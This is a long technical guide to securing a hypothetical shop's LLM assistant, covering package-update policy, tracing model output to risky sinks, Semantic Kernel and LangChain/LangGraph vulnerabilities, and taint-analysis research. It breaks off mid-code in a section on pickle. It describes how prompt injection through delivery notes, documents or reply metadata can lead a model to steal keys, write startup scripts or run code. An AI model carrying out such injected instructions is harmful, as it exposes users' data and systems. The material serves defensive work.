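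The pressure for speed probably helped the October attacker as well. On 14 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* that LiteLLM users should patch immediately. The malicious release followed a week later, approved under the rule that LiteLLM had relaxed to publish fixes faster. Users who had responded to the report by setting every build to take the newest version were exposed on the 21st, while those who had installed a specific patched version on the 14th and kept it were safe.

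### A three-day wait with a fast lane

LiteLLM's malicious releases of 2026 were on PyPI for 152 and 104 minutes, a total of 256 minutes in a year of 525,600. One urgent installation at a random time that year would have had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of installing a malicious release, while a pipeline that installed the newest version every day would have had a 17% chance of doing so at least once. Few packages have been compromised twice in one year, so both figures would be much lower for most packages.

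An occasional urgent update therefore carries a small risk, much smaller than that of automatic daily updates. The 1 in 2,000 figure is somewhat optimistic, because an attacker may time an attack for when users are rushing to update. Still, the fix is worth that risk when an attacker can reach a serious flaw within hours.

The shop should therefore wait three days before accepting any new release, unless an advisory names that version as the fix for a flaw that an outsider could exploit in one of the shop's own services. If the developer can't quickly establish whether outsiders can reach the flaw, she should assume they can.

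When a vulnerability needs an urgent fix, the developer first blocks access to the vulnerable part, for example by putting the server behind a login. This often takes minutes, and sometimes nothing better is available. For example, Clark writes that the newest PraisonAI release on PyPI was still vulnerable when the advisory came out.

Next she checks that the fix is genuine. The maintainers' advisory should name the exact version, and their repository should contain a matching release. LiteLLM's March versions and `agent-framework` 1.26.1 would have failed the second check. A release from a hijacked pipeline might pass it, so she also downloads the package without installing it and lists its contents:

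```
pip download --no-deps --only-binary=:all: langchain-core==1.2.5
unzip -l langchain_core-1.2.5-py3-none-any.whl
```

A new `.pth` file at the top level is a reason to stop and investigate. LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 and both `agent-framework` releases contained one. Checking the listing is quick but not conclusive, because some legitimate packages also use `.pth` files and the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 was hidden elsewhere.

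She then updates only the package that needs the fix, ideally to the nearest fixed version. An assistant running `langchain-core` 0.3.80 should go to 0.3.81 rather than 1.2.5, because a smaller change is easier to test and less likely to break something. uv's `exclude-newer-package` setting gives one package its own cut-off date while the wait still applies to the others. In pip, `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D` lifts the wait for everything being installed, including transitive dependencies, so she should combine it with `--no-deps`. She tests the new build on a machine without production secrets, deploys it the same day and saves the updated lockfile.

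Some of this can be automatic. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used tools that propose updates to a project's packages, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default, according to PyPI. A person should still approve the change, because the tools detect that a fix exists but don't determine whether the shop's assistant is exposed. A lockfile keeps out malicious releases, but it also keeps a vulnerable version in place for years if nobody updates it.

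## Tracing where model output goes

To learn whether an attacker could use a flaw like LangChain's against the online shop, somebody has to follow the model's output to every place where a program acts on it.

### Who can influence a reply

Any text in a request to the model can affect the reply. The model usually prioritises the shop's own instructions, but nothing guarantees this. The shop's code therefore has to treat the reply as if anyone who can add text to the request might have written it.

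Some of these people are easy to overlook, such as a customer who never opens the chat window. The record for order 4417 may include a delivery note that the customer typed at the checkout, and `look_up_order` returns it to the model with the rest of the record. If the note contains instructions and an employee later asks the assistant about the order, the instructions reach the model during the employee's session, which may have access to more data.

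A developer who cleans only the visible answer leaves the tool arguments unchecked, along with the metadata fields that Cyata warned about.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) points out that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to an ordinary weakness in a web application, such as a database query built from raw text, rather than creating the flaw itself. Defences that web developers already know therefore still work, provided someone notices that the model's output needs them.

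### What valid JSON proves

Many programs require the model to reply in JSON that matches a schema, a description of the expected fields and their types. This prevents crashes, but a reply can match the schema and still do harm. Suppose the shop's nightly job asks the model for the category and a summary of each complaint, then saves the summary as a web page for staff at `reports/<category>.html`. A hostile complaint might lead the model to return this:

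```json
{"category": "../website/index", "summary": "Parcel arrived late"}
```

The JSON is valid, and both fields contain text, as the schema requires. But `..` means "the folder above", so the job would overwrite the home page of the shop's website. A schema that permits only `delivery`, `refund`, `damage` and `other` would stop this. A schema can't restrict the summary this way, because that field has to accept any words.

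*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 pairs of a model input and a risky operation in the same Python file. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the input could get text through the model to the operation. They found that this was possible in 31% of all pairs and in 43% of those where the model had to reply in JSON. JSON probably does not cause the higher rate, since developers tend to ask for it when code will use the reply, but it clearly did not block the attacker's text.

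### The procedure

To trace the output of one model call, the shop's developer can work through these steps:

1. List every piece of text that goes into the call and who can write it, including tool results, retrieved documents and earlier conversations.
2. Treat the whole reply as coming from the least trusted person on that list.
3. Find every use of the reply in the code, including tool arguments and metadata, and follow each one until a program acts on it. If the reply goes into another model call, trace that call as well.
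4. Write down the worst value that could arrive at each of these places and what it would do there.
5. Put a check in the code that performs the action, just before it acts.

The check belongs at each destination because each one needs a different check. The apostrophe in the name O'Brien can end a piece of text early in a database query but is harmless on a web page, where the dangerous characters include `<`. A single filter right after the model call would have to allow for every later use. An instruction in the prompt, such as "only pass whole numbers to this tool", doesn't count as a check, because a prompt injection may override it.

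For the shop's assistant and its nightly complaints job, the result might look like this:

| Destination | What arrives there | What hostile output could do | Check |
| - | - | - | - |
| Database query | Order number from the tool call | Run database code, or fetch another customer's order | In `look_up_order`: accept whole numbers only, keep them separate from the query, take the customer's ID from the login |
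| Web page | The assistant's answer | Run a script in the customer's browser, or send data out through an image address | In the page: display the answer as plain text, load no images from other sites |
| File path | Complaint category | Overwrite a file elsewhere | In the nightly job: accept four fixed categories |
| Template | Complaint summary, in an email to staff | Run template commands | In the mail code: insert the summary as a value, never as part of the template |
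| Log | Every step, through tracing | Forge entries, or send control codes to a terminal | In the log viewer: remove control codes |
| Saved state | The whole conversation, with metadata | Become an unexpected object on reloading | In the code that reloads it |
| Cache | Nothing at present | Show one customer's hostile answer to others | If the shop adds a cache: keep each customer's answers separate |
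| Code evaluation | Nothing in the shop's own code | Run any command | Keep it that way, and check the framework |

The rows with "nothing" are worth keeping because they show that somebody looked. The check for the database query needs only a few lines, simplified here:

```python
def look_up_order(order: int, runtime: ToolRuntime):
    customer = runtime.context.user_id  # from the login, not the model
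    return db.execute(
        "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = %s AND customer_id = %s",
        (order, customer))
```

The database receives the query and the two values separately, so it never treats the order number as code. The query returns nothing if the order belongs to somebody else.

The developer can test the table by typing an unusual string, such as `trace-90317`, into a delivery note and asking the assistant to repeat the note. She then searches the database, logs, saved conversations and web pages for the string. If it turns up somewhere that isn't in the table, she has missed a destination. Model output may still reach places where she doesn't find the string, because the model might have left it out this time.

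### OWASP's guidance

The checks in the table largely follow OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which advises developers to treat the model like any other user, validate what it sends to internal functions, and encode its output for the place where it will appear. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, which restricts the scripts and images a page may load in the browser. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* adds that programs should never run model output automatically, and that narrow permissions reduce the damage when a check fails.

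OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its ten main risks for language model applications on 3 August. Output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). However, the entry now also covers terminals and programs that automatically fetch whatever a reply links to.

Fetching an address can leak data contained in the address. If the assistant's answer includes an image whose address contains the customer's order history, the browser sends that history to the image's server as soon as it displays the answer. Logs can also be dangerous to staff who read them in a terminal. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that control codes can clear the screen, display fake prompts and, in some terminals, run code.

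The drop to tenth place is a poor reason to spend less time on output. OWASP bases three quarters of its ranking on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on data from real incidents. The categories also overlap. An attack may begin with prompt injection (first on the list), use a tool the model should not have had (third) and end with unchecked output (tenth), so its effect on the ranking depends on how somebody classifies it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) links output handling to two older weaknesses, faulty encoding and unsafe deserialisation, the latter being the danger in the table's saved-state row.

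### A search value that became code

The shop's developer found nothing in her own program that evaluates code, but a framework may evaluate model output as code without her knowledge. In May 2026 Microsoft described such a flaw in the Python edition of its Semantic Kernel framework.

Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the flaw with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel then built a filter to select the matching records. It wrote the filter as a line of Python text with the city inside, and passed that text to `eval`, which runs it. In simplified form:

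```python
# Vulnerable: the city becomes part of the code
keep = eval(f"lambda x: x.city == '{city}'")

# Safe: the city remains data
keep = lambda x: x.city == city
```

In the first version, a quotation mark in a city name can end the text early, and Python runs the rest as code. With a single prompt, the researchers made the agent open the calculator on its own machine, a common, harmless way to show that an attacker could have run anything.

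The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, has the maximum severity score of 10 in MITRE's official record, *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026). It affects versions before 1.39.4. The attack also requires a way to influence the agent's input and a search tool that uses Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store with the default filter. A team that keeps its vectors in a separate database could therefore run an affected version without being exposed to this attack. For teams that couldn't update, the record suggested not using the in-memory store in production.

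Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger and added three safeguards. The framework accepted only filters written as lambda expressions, which are small one-line Python functions. It rejected filters containing any name on a list of dangerous names, and it ran the filter without Python's built-in functions. The attack got past all three. Its code was inside a valid lambda expression and used dangerous names that were not on the list. Removing the built-in functions did not stop it, because every Python object is linked to its type, and code can follow such links to other parts of the running program.

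A longer blocklist would have stopped that attack, but nobody can list every way to misuse a language as flexible as Python. A search filter needs only a few operations, so version 1.39.4 permits only comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic, fixed values and a few safe functions. The only variable a filter may refer to is the record it is checking. The developers kept a blocklist as an extra safeguard.

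Mistakes in an allowlist are also easier to notice than mistakes in a blocklist. If the developers leave out a harmless operation, somebody's search stops working and they hear about it, whereas a dangerous name missing from a blocklist causes no visible problem until an attacker finds the gap. The fixed version still evaluates text as code, so it depends on every permitted operation being as harmless as the developers believe. The second line of the example avoids that risk for a simple search like this one.

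### A helper that became a tool

The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in Semantic Kernel's .NET edition. A plugin called SessionsPythonPlugin lets an agent run Python code in a sandbox, an isolated container in Microsoft's cloud. The code cannot access the host, the machine that runs the agent. Helper functions on the host copy files into and out of the sandbox.

One of these helpers, `DownloadFileAsync`, carried the `[KernelFunction]` attribute by mistake. Semantic Kernel offers every function with that attribute to the model as a tool, so the model could choose where on the host to save a file, and nothing checked the location. A prompt injection could make the model write a harmful script in the sandbox, then save it to the host's Windows startup folder, where it would run the next time somebody signed in.

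The upload helper had a similar problem in both the Python and .NET editions. It accepted the path of any file on the host, so an attacker could have the agent copy passwords or SSH keys into the sandbox.

Version 1.71.0 removed the label, so the model can no longer call the download helper. When a developer's own code calls the helper, the new version can also resolve the full path, including any `..`, and refuse locations outside a list of permitted folders. Upload protection is optional, so a team that updates should also check whether it is switched on.

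Microsoft says all .NET versions before 1.71.0 are vulnerable. The attack it describes requires the Python plugin, so an agent without that plugin is probably not exposed. Updating is still easier than proving that no agent uses the plugin.

Searching the shop's own code would have revealed neither flaw, because both the evaluation and the mistaken label were in the framework. But a developer can easily catch the mistaken label by logging one request to the model and comparing the tools it describes with the ones she meant to offer. An automatic test can repeat the comparison for every build and fail if a new name appears, which would also catch a tool that a framework update adds.

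### Tools that trace the flow automatically

Tracing by hand is practical for one assistant but not for hundreds. Taint analysis automates the tracing for ordinary software. It marks data from an untrusted source as "tainted", follows it through the code and raises an alert if the data reaches a risky operation, called a sink.

At a model call, an analysis tool has no code to follow. Xu, Cheng and colleagues write that established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep do not treat a model's reply as a source, so they lose track of any data flow that passes through it. A clean report from one of these tools is therefore little evidence that model output is handled safely, unless somebody has added rules for it.

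Their own tool, PRISM, handles the model and the code separately. Three language models first label how each input shows up in the reply: copied, summarised, reduced to a yes or no, ignored, and so on. PRISM drops the inputs that leave no trace. For the rest, a language model reads the program and judges whether the reply reaches the sink. Xu and colleagues compared the results with the reviewers' verdicts on the 353 pairs:

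| Method | Real flows found | Alerts that were false |
| - | - | - |
| Flag every pair | 100% | 69% |
| Ask a language model about the whole path at once | 39–68% | 30–42% |
| PRISM | 88–94% | 27–30% |

The ranges cover four language models. The reviewers found 22 of the 62 files vulnerable. An attacker could run program code in seven of them, database code in seven and shell commands in five. Two let the attacker choose an address for the server to contact, and one deserialised data unsafely. The sample included only files with a risky operation, so the one-third rate can't be generalised to all applications.

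The share of false alerts could be much higher in ordinary use than in the test. Judging by the percentages in the results, PRISM's best version raised about 142 alerts, of which 39 were false (the paper's text gives 17, which does not fit those percentages). It therefore wrongly flagged 16% of the 243 safe pairs. Nearly a third of the pairs in the test were real flows. If only 50 of a company's 1,000 pairs were real flows, PRISM would, at the same error rates, find 47 of them and wrongly flag 152 of the 950 safe pairs. About three quarters of its alerts would be false.

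The method in the first row of the table is also an unusually weak baseline, because it flags every risky operation in a file, even one that the model's reply never reaches. In PRISM's larger collection of 8,119 inputs and replies, only 7% of inputs left no trace in the reply, so most of those false alerts probably came from the code after the model call. Ordinary taint analysis can already follow that code, so a company could probably avoid many of them by adding a rule that marks every model reply as tainted.

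In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the unused inputs more efficiently. Their tool measures attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes, and learns from labelled examples when attention indicates that the model used an input. They tested it on code from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, where 12–14% of inputs did not reach the output. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that did reach the output, the tool dropped 44–66% of the unused ones.

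For every 1,000 inputs, of which about 130 are unused, Sightline would remove 57 to 85 unnecessary warnings and miss around nine real flows. The 1% miss rate is an average that holds when new calls resemble those used to calibrate the tool, and attackers have good reason to send different ones. In one test with an AI agent, Sightline removed about half the unnecessary labels and a security policy still blocked every attack. Even so, treating every input as able to affect the reply is safer and produces few extra alerts.

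Other tools reduce false alarms by trying the attack. AgentFuzz looks for paths from a user's prompt to a dangerous operation, then has a language model write prompts that might trigger them, according to *No Attack Required* (2026). *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes ChainFuzzer, which does similar work for flows that pass through several tools. A successful attack confirms that the path is real, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because a different prompt might have worked.

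There has been evidence for several years that such flaws are common in public code. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites a study that found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks. The study also tested 51 applications and found that 17 were vulnerable. Of these, 16 let an attacker run code on the server.

A company with many services should first trace the ones whose models write code or commands. In PRISM's test, attackers could reach a sink in 52 of 61 pairs where the model wrote code and in seven of eight where it wrote shell commands, but in none of the 11 where it wrote a general summary.

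An application that relies on a model's safety training to stop prompt injection could become vulnerable when somebody switches it to another model, even if its own code stays the same. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce the closed prompt-injection vulnerabilities of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, on two models from 2025. Only six still worked, and the researchers credit the models' safety training for stopping the rest.

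## How stored data becomes live objects in LangChain and LangGraph

The table tracing the shop's model output left out the check for saved conversations, which could become unexpected objects when the program reloads them. Flaws that researchers found in LangChain and LangGraph in 2025 and 2026 show how this can happen.

### Plain data that looks like an object

LangChain's `dumps()` function serialises data as JSON text, and `loads()` rebuilds it. `dumpd()` and `load()` do the same with Python dictionaries instead of text. JSON has no type for a chat message or a prompt template, so LangChain describes each of its own objects in a dictionary with a special key, `lc`. The other entries give the object's class and the values to fill in. When `loads()` finds such a dictionary, it builds the object.

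Ordinary data can also contain an `lc` key. The serialisation functions should have escaped such data, which means labelling it as plain, but they stored it unchanged. This December 2025 flaw is CVE-2025-68664, also known as LangGrinch.

The code below saves a plain dictionary and reloads it:

```python
from langchain_core.load import dumps, loads

note = {"lc": 1, "type": "constructor",
        "id": ["langchain_core", "messages", "human", "HumanMessage"],
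        "kwargs": {"content": "Parcel arrived late"}}

restored = loads(dumps({"note": note}))
```

The program should get the same dictionary back. In vulnerable versions it gets something else:

| Version | Text in storage | `restored["note"]` after reloading |
| - | - | - |
| Before the fix | `{"note": {"lc": 1, ...}}` | A chat message object containing "Parcel arrived late" |
| After the fix | `{"note": {"__lc_escaped__": {"lc": 1, ...}}}` | The original dictionary |

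The fixed version wraps the suspicious dictionary in a second one, and the reading code removes the wrapper without building any objects. The patched code, as reproduced by Supermodel Tools, also wraps any dictionary whose only key is `__lc_escaped__`. Otherwise the reading code would treat that dictionary as a wrapper and remove part of the original data.

Porat first asked what an attacker could do by controlling the input to `load()`, then looked for a way to get hostile data there. The vulnerability came from a missing step in `dumps()`, which people had overlooked for two and a half years, according to Cyata.

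### From a model's reply to the deserialiser

An application could run the vulnerable code without its developer calling `loads()`. A model's reply reaches LangChain as a message object with metadata fields such as `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`. If a prompt injection gets a dictionary with an `lc` key into one of these fields, any LangChain feature that serialises and reloads the message may build the object the dictionary describes.

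GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) lists 12 vulnerable patterns of use:

| Purpose | Vulnerable use |
| - | - |
| Reporting progress while a model works | `astream_events(version="v1")`; `astream_log()` |
| Remembering conversations and replies | `RunnableWithMessageHistory`; caches from `langchain-community` |
| Storing documents | `InMemoryVectorStore.load()`; `create_lc_store` or `create_kv_docstore`; `MultiVectorRetriever` with byte stores |
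| Loading shared prompts and past runs | `hub.pull`; `StringRunEvaluatorChain`; `LangSmithRunChatLoader` |
| The developer's own code | Serialising untrusted data and reloading it; loading untrusted data directly |

According to the advisory, the most common route is through the metadata fields of a reply while the application streams it, passing on results as they arrive. Version 2 of `astream_events` is safe. LangGraph's checkpointer is not on the list because it has its own serialiser.

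Neither public account shows the whole attack starting from a prompt. GitHub's sample code begins with a dictionary that the attacker already controls, and Cyata withheld its working exploit to give companies time to update. So it is unclear how reliably an attacker can get a model to put the right structure in the right field.

The sample also mistakenly passes JSON text to `load()`, which expects parsed data. On a vulnerable version, the sample would fail with an error and reveal no secret, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the version is safe. Replacing `load()` with `loads()` corrects this.

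### What an attacker could build, and what it could steal

Even before the fix, LangChain built an object described in the text only if its class was on an allowlist of classes from trusted packages. GitHub names three of these packages, `langchain_core`, `langchain` and `langchain_community`. Cyata describes a longer list that includes the packages for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The difference matters because the most damaging class Porat found was in `langchain_aws`, the Amazon package.

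Most classes on the list only hold data, but some also take actions when a program creates an object from them. For example, `ChatBedrockConverse`, which connects to Amazon's model service, makes a web request to an address taken from the object's description. An attacker who controls that description could therefore make the application's server contact a machine of their choosing.

The way LangChain handles API keys made this much worse. When LangChain saves a chat model, it can write a reference to the API key instead of the key itself, which keeps the key out of storage. On reloading, `loads()` by default looked up the named secret in the program's environment variables. An attacker who could insert an object description could therefore also insert a reference to any environment variable.

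The attacker had to know the variable's exact name. `OPENAI_API_KEY` is easy to guess because it is the usual name for that key. A database password stored under a name the shop's developer made up would be harder to find.

A stolen value could reach the attacker in two ways. If the reloaded data went back into the conversation, the model might repeat the secret in an answer. Otherwise, the attacker could combine the two weaknesses by using a description of `ChatBedrockConverse` to place the secret in the header of the request the object sends when created. This second method could let an attacker steal a key by planting instructions in a document, without seeing any replies.

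Porat tried to run code on the server but did not find a way to do it with `loads()` alone. He came closest with `PromptTemplate`, an allowed class that accepts Jinja2 templates. These can run Python code, but only when a program fills them in, so the application would have to load the hostile template and then fill it in. Cyata suspects that a direct route exists but has not confirmed one.

The severity score of 9.3 fits these limits. It is based on a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and no impact on availability. An attacker who steals a database password might still get much further.

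### The December fix

Escaping protects data that the application serialises itself. It does nothing against an attacker who writes the serialised text directly, for example in a prompt shared on LangChain's hub, because that attacker simply leaves out the wrapper. LangChain's maintainers therefore also restricted what the reading functions do by default:

- The default allowlist covers only certain classes from `langchain_core`, which excludes `ChatBedrockConverse`.
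- The functions no longer look up secrets in environment variables.
- They refuse Jinja2 templates.

These changes can break existing programs, and the advisory is inconsistent about which ones. It says saved `ChatOpenAI` models will load without changes, but that class belongs to the OpenAI package, which the new default does not cover. A team that stores whole model objects should test that they still load before updating a live service.

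The JavaScript edition has a related flaw, CVE-2025-68665. According to GitHub, its fixed version also stops reading secrets from the environment and reports an error when it cannot find a secret.

An earlier version of LangChain's *load* page described the new default allowlist as safe for simple data such as messages and documents. The current version calls it unsafe for untrusted data and recommends either the narrower `allowed_objects='messages'` or an explicit list of message classes. A comment in the page's sample code still labels the default "recommended", so a developer who copies the sample could miss the warning.

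The narrower setting matters because even a valid object can do harm. LangChain now advises developers to treat serialised data as "executable configuration rather than plain text". For instance, a saved chat model can include the address of the server it sends requests to. `loads()` restores that address no matter who wrote it, so an attacker could receive the shop's prompts and customer data. LangChain considers this expected behaviour and does not remove such addresses.

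Shared prompts carry the same risk. Programs can download other people's prompts from LangSmith's public hub, and these prompts can include model settings. PyPA's *LangSmith SDK* (2026), a record in the Python community's advisory database, explains that earlier versions of the download functions did not distinguish a stranger's prompt from one belonging to the user's own organisation. An attacker could exploit this without prompt injection, by publishing a prompt that somebody then chose to load.

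### Older features that kept the broad allowlist

The December defaults apply only where the calling code doesn't override them. Some older parts of LangChain called `load()` with `allowed_objects="all"`, which permits every class on LangChain's full list. This became CVE-2026-44843 in May 2026.

According to PyPA's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026), an application is exposed only if all four of these conditions hold:

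1. It accepts structured input, such as JSON, from an untrusted user or network request.
2. It does not reduce that input to a fixed, harmless form before passing it to LangChain.
3. The attacker's nested dictionaries or lists survive in the inputs or outputs that LangChain records for a run.
4. It uses a feature that later deserialises that record.

The known features are `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, `astream_log()` and version 1 of `astream_events`, all of which were on the December list.

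Suppose the shop's website passed the whole JSON body of a customer's request to LangChain, and the assistant kept its history with `RunnableWithMessageHistory`. A customer could send a description of a `SystemMessage`, which normally holds the developer's instructions. LangChain would build the message and save it. In later turns, the model would receive the customer's text as an instruction from the shop for as long as the history existed.

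The real assistant takes only the text of the customer's question, so the second condition is not met and the attack fails. It also stores its history with LangGraph. The shop's `langchain-core` 1.2.5 contains the December fix but not this one, so the shop runs an affected version but is not exposed.

PyPA also lists credential theft and requests to an attacker's server as possible effects if a reachable class reads secrets or contacts the network when a program creates an instance of it, but its record includes no demonstration of either. On 27 May, CISA recorded no exploitation and a "partial" technical impact, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026).

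The same release fixed a gap in the escaping added in December. LangChain checks for its own references to secrets, which presumably have to stay unescaped to work. An attacker could make a description of some other object pass this check, and `dumps()` would then store it without a wrapper. Porat, who found the original flaw, was among the people who reported the gap.

LangChain's maintainers deprecated the three old features instead of continuing to support broad loading in them. They also plan to make developers specify which classes `load()` may build. An application that still depends on the old features has to move to LangChain's newer streaming and memory methods, which takes more work than updating a package.

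### How LangGraph rebuilds a checkpoint

LangGraph's checkpointer normally saves data in MessagePack, a binary format more compact than JSON. MessagePack has numbers, text and lists, and developers can add extension types for anything else. One of LangGraph's extensions stores three items: the name of a Python module, the name of something in that module, and a value to pass to it. In simplified form, the reading code did this:

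```python
def rebuild(module, name, value):
    return getattr(importlib.import_module(module), name)(value)

rebuild("decimal", "Decimal", "19.99")  # the price 19.99
```

The function loads the module `decimal`, finds `Decimal` in it and calls it with the text `19.99`. The result is the decimal number that the program saved.

In Python, a program creates an object by calling its class, just as it calls a function. Code that can create an object of any class can therefore also call any function by name. Python's standard modules include functions that run operating-system commands, and LangGraph's checkpoint-reading code did not exclude them. This flaw, CVE-2026-28277, allowed an attacker who controlled the bytes of a checkpoint to run commands on the server as soon as LangGraph loaded it.

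An attacker would normally need write access to the checkpoint database to exploit this flaw, so GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) rates it as moderate. Someone who can alter the database has already caused a serious incident, but the flaw also lets them reach the assistant's own process and its secrets. LangGraph's maintainers reported no known attacks and said they knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments.

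*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), published by the security company Check Point, describes an attack that worked against older installations without requiring write access to the database.

### How a search could return a forged checkpoint

The attack went through LangGraph's checkpointer for SQLite, a small database that keeps everything in one file. Each checkpoint has metadata, such as a user's name, and the function `get_state_history()` can search for checkpoints by that metadata. A search has a field name and a value. Suppose a shop stores the order number in the metadata and lets customers look up old conversations:

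```python
# The customer chooses only the value
graph.get_state_history(config, filter={"order": number})

# The customer also chooses the field name
graph.get_state_history(config, filter={field: number})
```

The checkpointer sent the value to the database separately from the query, as the shop's `look_up_order` does with its order number, but it inserted the field name directly into the query text. The first version is safe because the developer wrote the field name, whereas in the second a customer could supply a "field name" containing database code. This flaw, CVE-2025-67644, lets a user bypass the search conditions and read other people's checkpoints, according to GitHub's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025).

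Porat combined the two flaws in four steps:

1. The attacker prepares a MessagePack checkpoint that names a function to call and the value to pass to it.
2. The attacker sends a search whose field name alters the query. SQL, the database's query language, allows one query to append rows to the results of another, so the altered query returns an extra row containing the prepared checkpoint.
3. LangGraph treats the extra row as a stored checkpoint and deserialises it.
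4. The extension code calls the function the attacker named.

The forged checkpoint exists only in the search results and doesn't have to be stored in the database, so an attacker can run code on the server using only a feature meant for reading history.

The attack worked only if a team hosted LangGraph itself, ran versions without the fixes, used the SQLite checkpointer, and let untrusted users choose field names in a history search. LangChain's hosted service, LangSmith Deployment, was safe because it runs PostgreSQL and doesn't let customers install their own checkpointer. The online shop was safe too, since it uses PostgreSQL and offers no history search.

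A similar query flaw, CVE-2026-27022, affected the checkpointer for the Redis database. Porat says Redis users are also at risk if they expose the same search function, but he demonstrates code execution only with SQLite. He also found that the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers inserted some values that were meant to be numbers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into queries. Python does not enforce declared types, so an application that passed on unchecked input could have sent text instead. LangChain's maintainers regarded fixing the result limit as extra hardening because an application would have to ignore the function's declared types to be vulnerable.

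The maintainers also noted that users who can choose field names probably already have legitimate access to the database. That is plausible for an internal administration page but much less so for a customer website. Even for an administrator, permission to read every conversation should not include the ability to run commands on the server.

Porat reported the flaws on 19 November 2025. The fix for the SQLite query, released on 10 December, was enough to break the attack, and the change to MessagePack loading followed on 5 March 2026. The March advisory's statement that no practical attack was known is therefore reasonable for installations with the December fix. But a team that read only that advisory and still had the old SQLite package could easily have underestimated its risk.

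### Updating LangGraph does not turn on the protection

The March release added an allowlist for MessagePack types, but left it off by default. LangGraph logs a warning when it meets a type it does not recognise, then rebuilds it anyway. LangGraph (2026), in the documentation for a version released on 14 November, still describes this as the default and advises new applications to set an environment variable:

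```
LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK=true
```

In this strict mode, LangGraph always accepts a small set of safe types, such as dates and decimal numbers. It also accepts common LangChain messages and the data types that the developer declared for the agent's state. A version scanner cannot detect whether strict mode is on, so it may report a package as fixed while the application still accepts any type.

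The permissive default probably exists to keep old applications working. In strict mode, an object of an unlisted type can come back as a plain dictionary, according to *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, a post on LangChain's forum about software from the automation company UiPath. If the shop stored its own `Refund` object but didn't list its type, code that reads `refund.amount` would fail when a customer resumed the conversation. UiPath's integration also produced a warning every time users resumed an agent, and people tend to stop reading such frequent warnings.

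Strict mode has two gaps. Some checkpointers do not support the automatic list, and LangGraph may then skip the check with only a warning. A developer can also replace the function that rebuilds extension types, and the replacement may ignore the allowlist. A team with a custom checkpointer should therefore test that it refuses an unlisted type.

Each checkpoint has a label giving its format, and the code that reads the checkpoint uses this label to choose a decoding method. LangGraph wrote new checkpoints in MessagePack but could still read older ones in JSON. An attacker who supplies a whole checkpoint also supplies the label, so they can choose the weakest method still available. Pickle, a Python format that can run code by design, was off by default.

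The JSON method has had flaws that could allow code execution, although Porat set it aside because, in his account, it did not lead to code execution. GitHub's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* describes code execution through JSON checkpoints in versions before 3.0. PyPA's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) describes another such flaw, which lasted until version 4.1.1. Exploiting it required write access to the stored checkpoints, and the maintainers knew of no attacks.

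The maintainers fixed the later flaw by removing dangerous code for rebuilding objects. LangGraph had kept this code to load old conversations, long after it switched to MessagePack and stopped writing data that needed it. Some data saved before October 2025 now loads as dictionaries.

### Who has to control what

In all these deserialisation flaws, the stored data could select what the program would create or call, and the program allowed more choices than it needed. The attacks differ in how hostile data gets in:

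| Flaw | What the attacker must control | What the application must do | Worst result shown or described |
| - | - | - | - |
| CVE-2025-68664 (LangGrinch) | A dictionary in data the application handles, possibly through a model's reply | Serialise and reload it, or load it directly | Theft of secrets; code execution if the application later fills in a hostile Jinja2 template that it has loaded |
| CVE-2026-44843 | Structured input that LangChain keeps intact | Use one of the older features | False messages in the history, possibly theft of secrets |
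| CVE-2026-28277 alone | The bytes of a stored checkpoint | Load that checkpoint | Code execution |
| CVE-2026-28277 with CVE-2025-67644 | A field name in a history search | Use the SQLite checkpointer and expose the search | Code execution |

Restricting write access to the database is the main protection against CVE-2026-28277 when that flaw is exploited alone. It does not stop LangGrinch, because the application writes the hostile data with its own valid password. It does not stop the combined attack either, because the forged checkpoint is never stored.

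Accepting only plain text from customers blocks the request-based attack in CVE-2026-44843 but not LangGrinch, where the dangerous structure can first appear in the model's reply.

An allowlist in the reading code limits the damage in every case, if the allowed classes are harmless. LangChain always had an allowlist, but it included `ChatBedrockConverse`, which was not harmless. For the shop, this means updating `langchain-core` to a version that includes the May fix, turning on LangGraph's strict mode, and checking that old conversations still resume correctly.

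## Pickle in model files and between inference servers

The shop's assistant uses models that OpenAI hosts, so the shop has never loaded a model file. Suppose the shop decides to save money by running its own models. It downloads an embedding model and a chat model from Hugging Face, and serves the chat model with SGLang, an open-source inference server. Both steps can involve pickle, the Python format that LangGraph disables by default because loading it can run code.

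### How loading a pickle runs code

Pickle is part of Python's standard library and can save almost any Python object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Some instructions supply a number or a piece of text, while others import a function by name and call it.

A class can choose which function Python calls on loading by defining a method named `__reduce__`. This harmless example chooses `print`:

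```python
import pickle

class Parcel:
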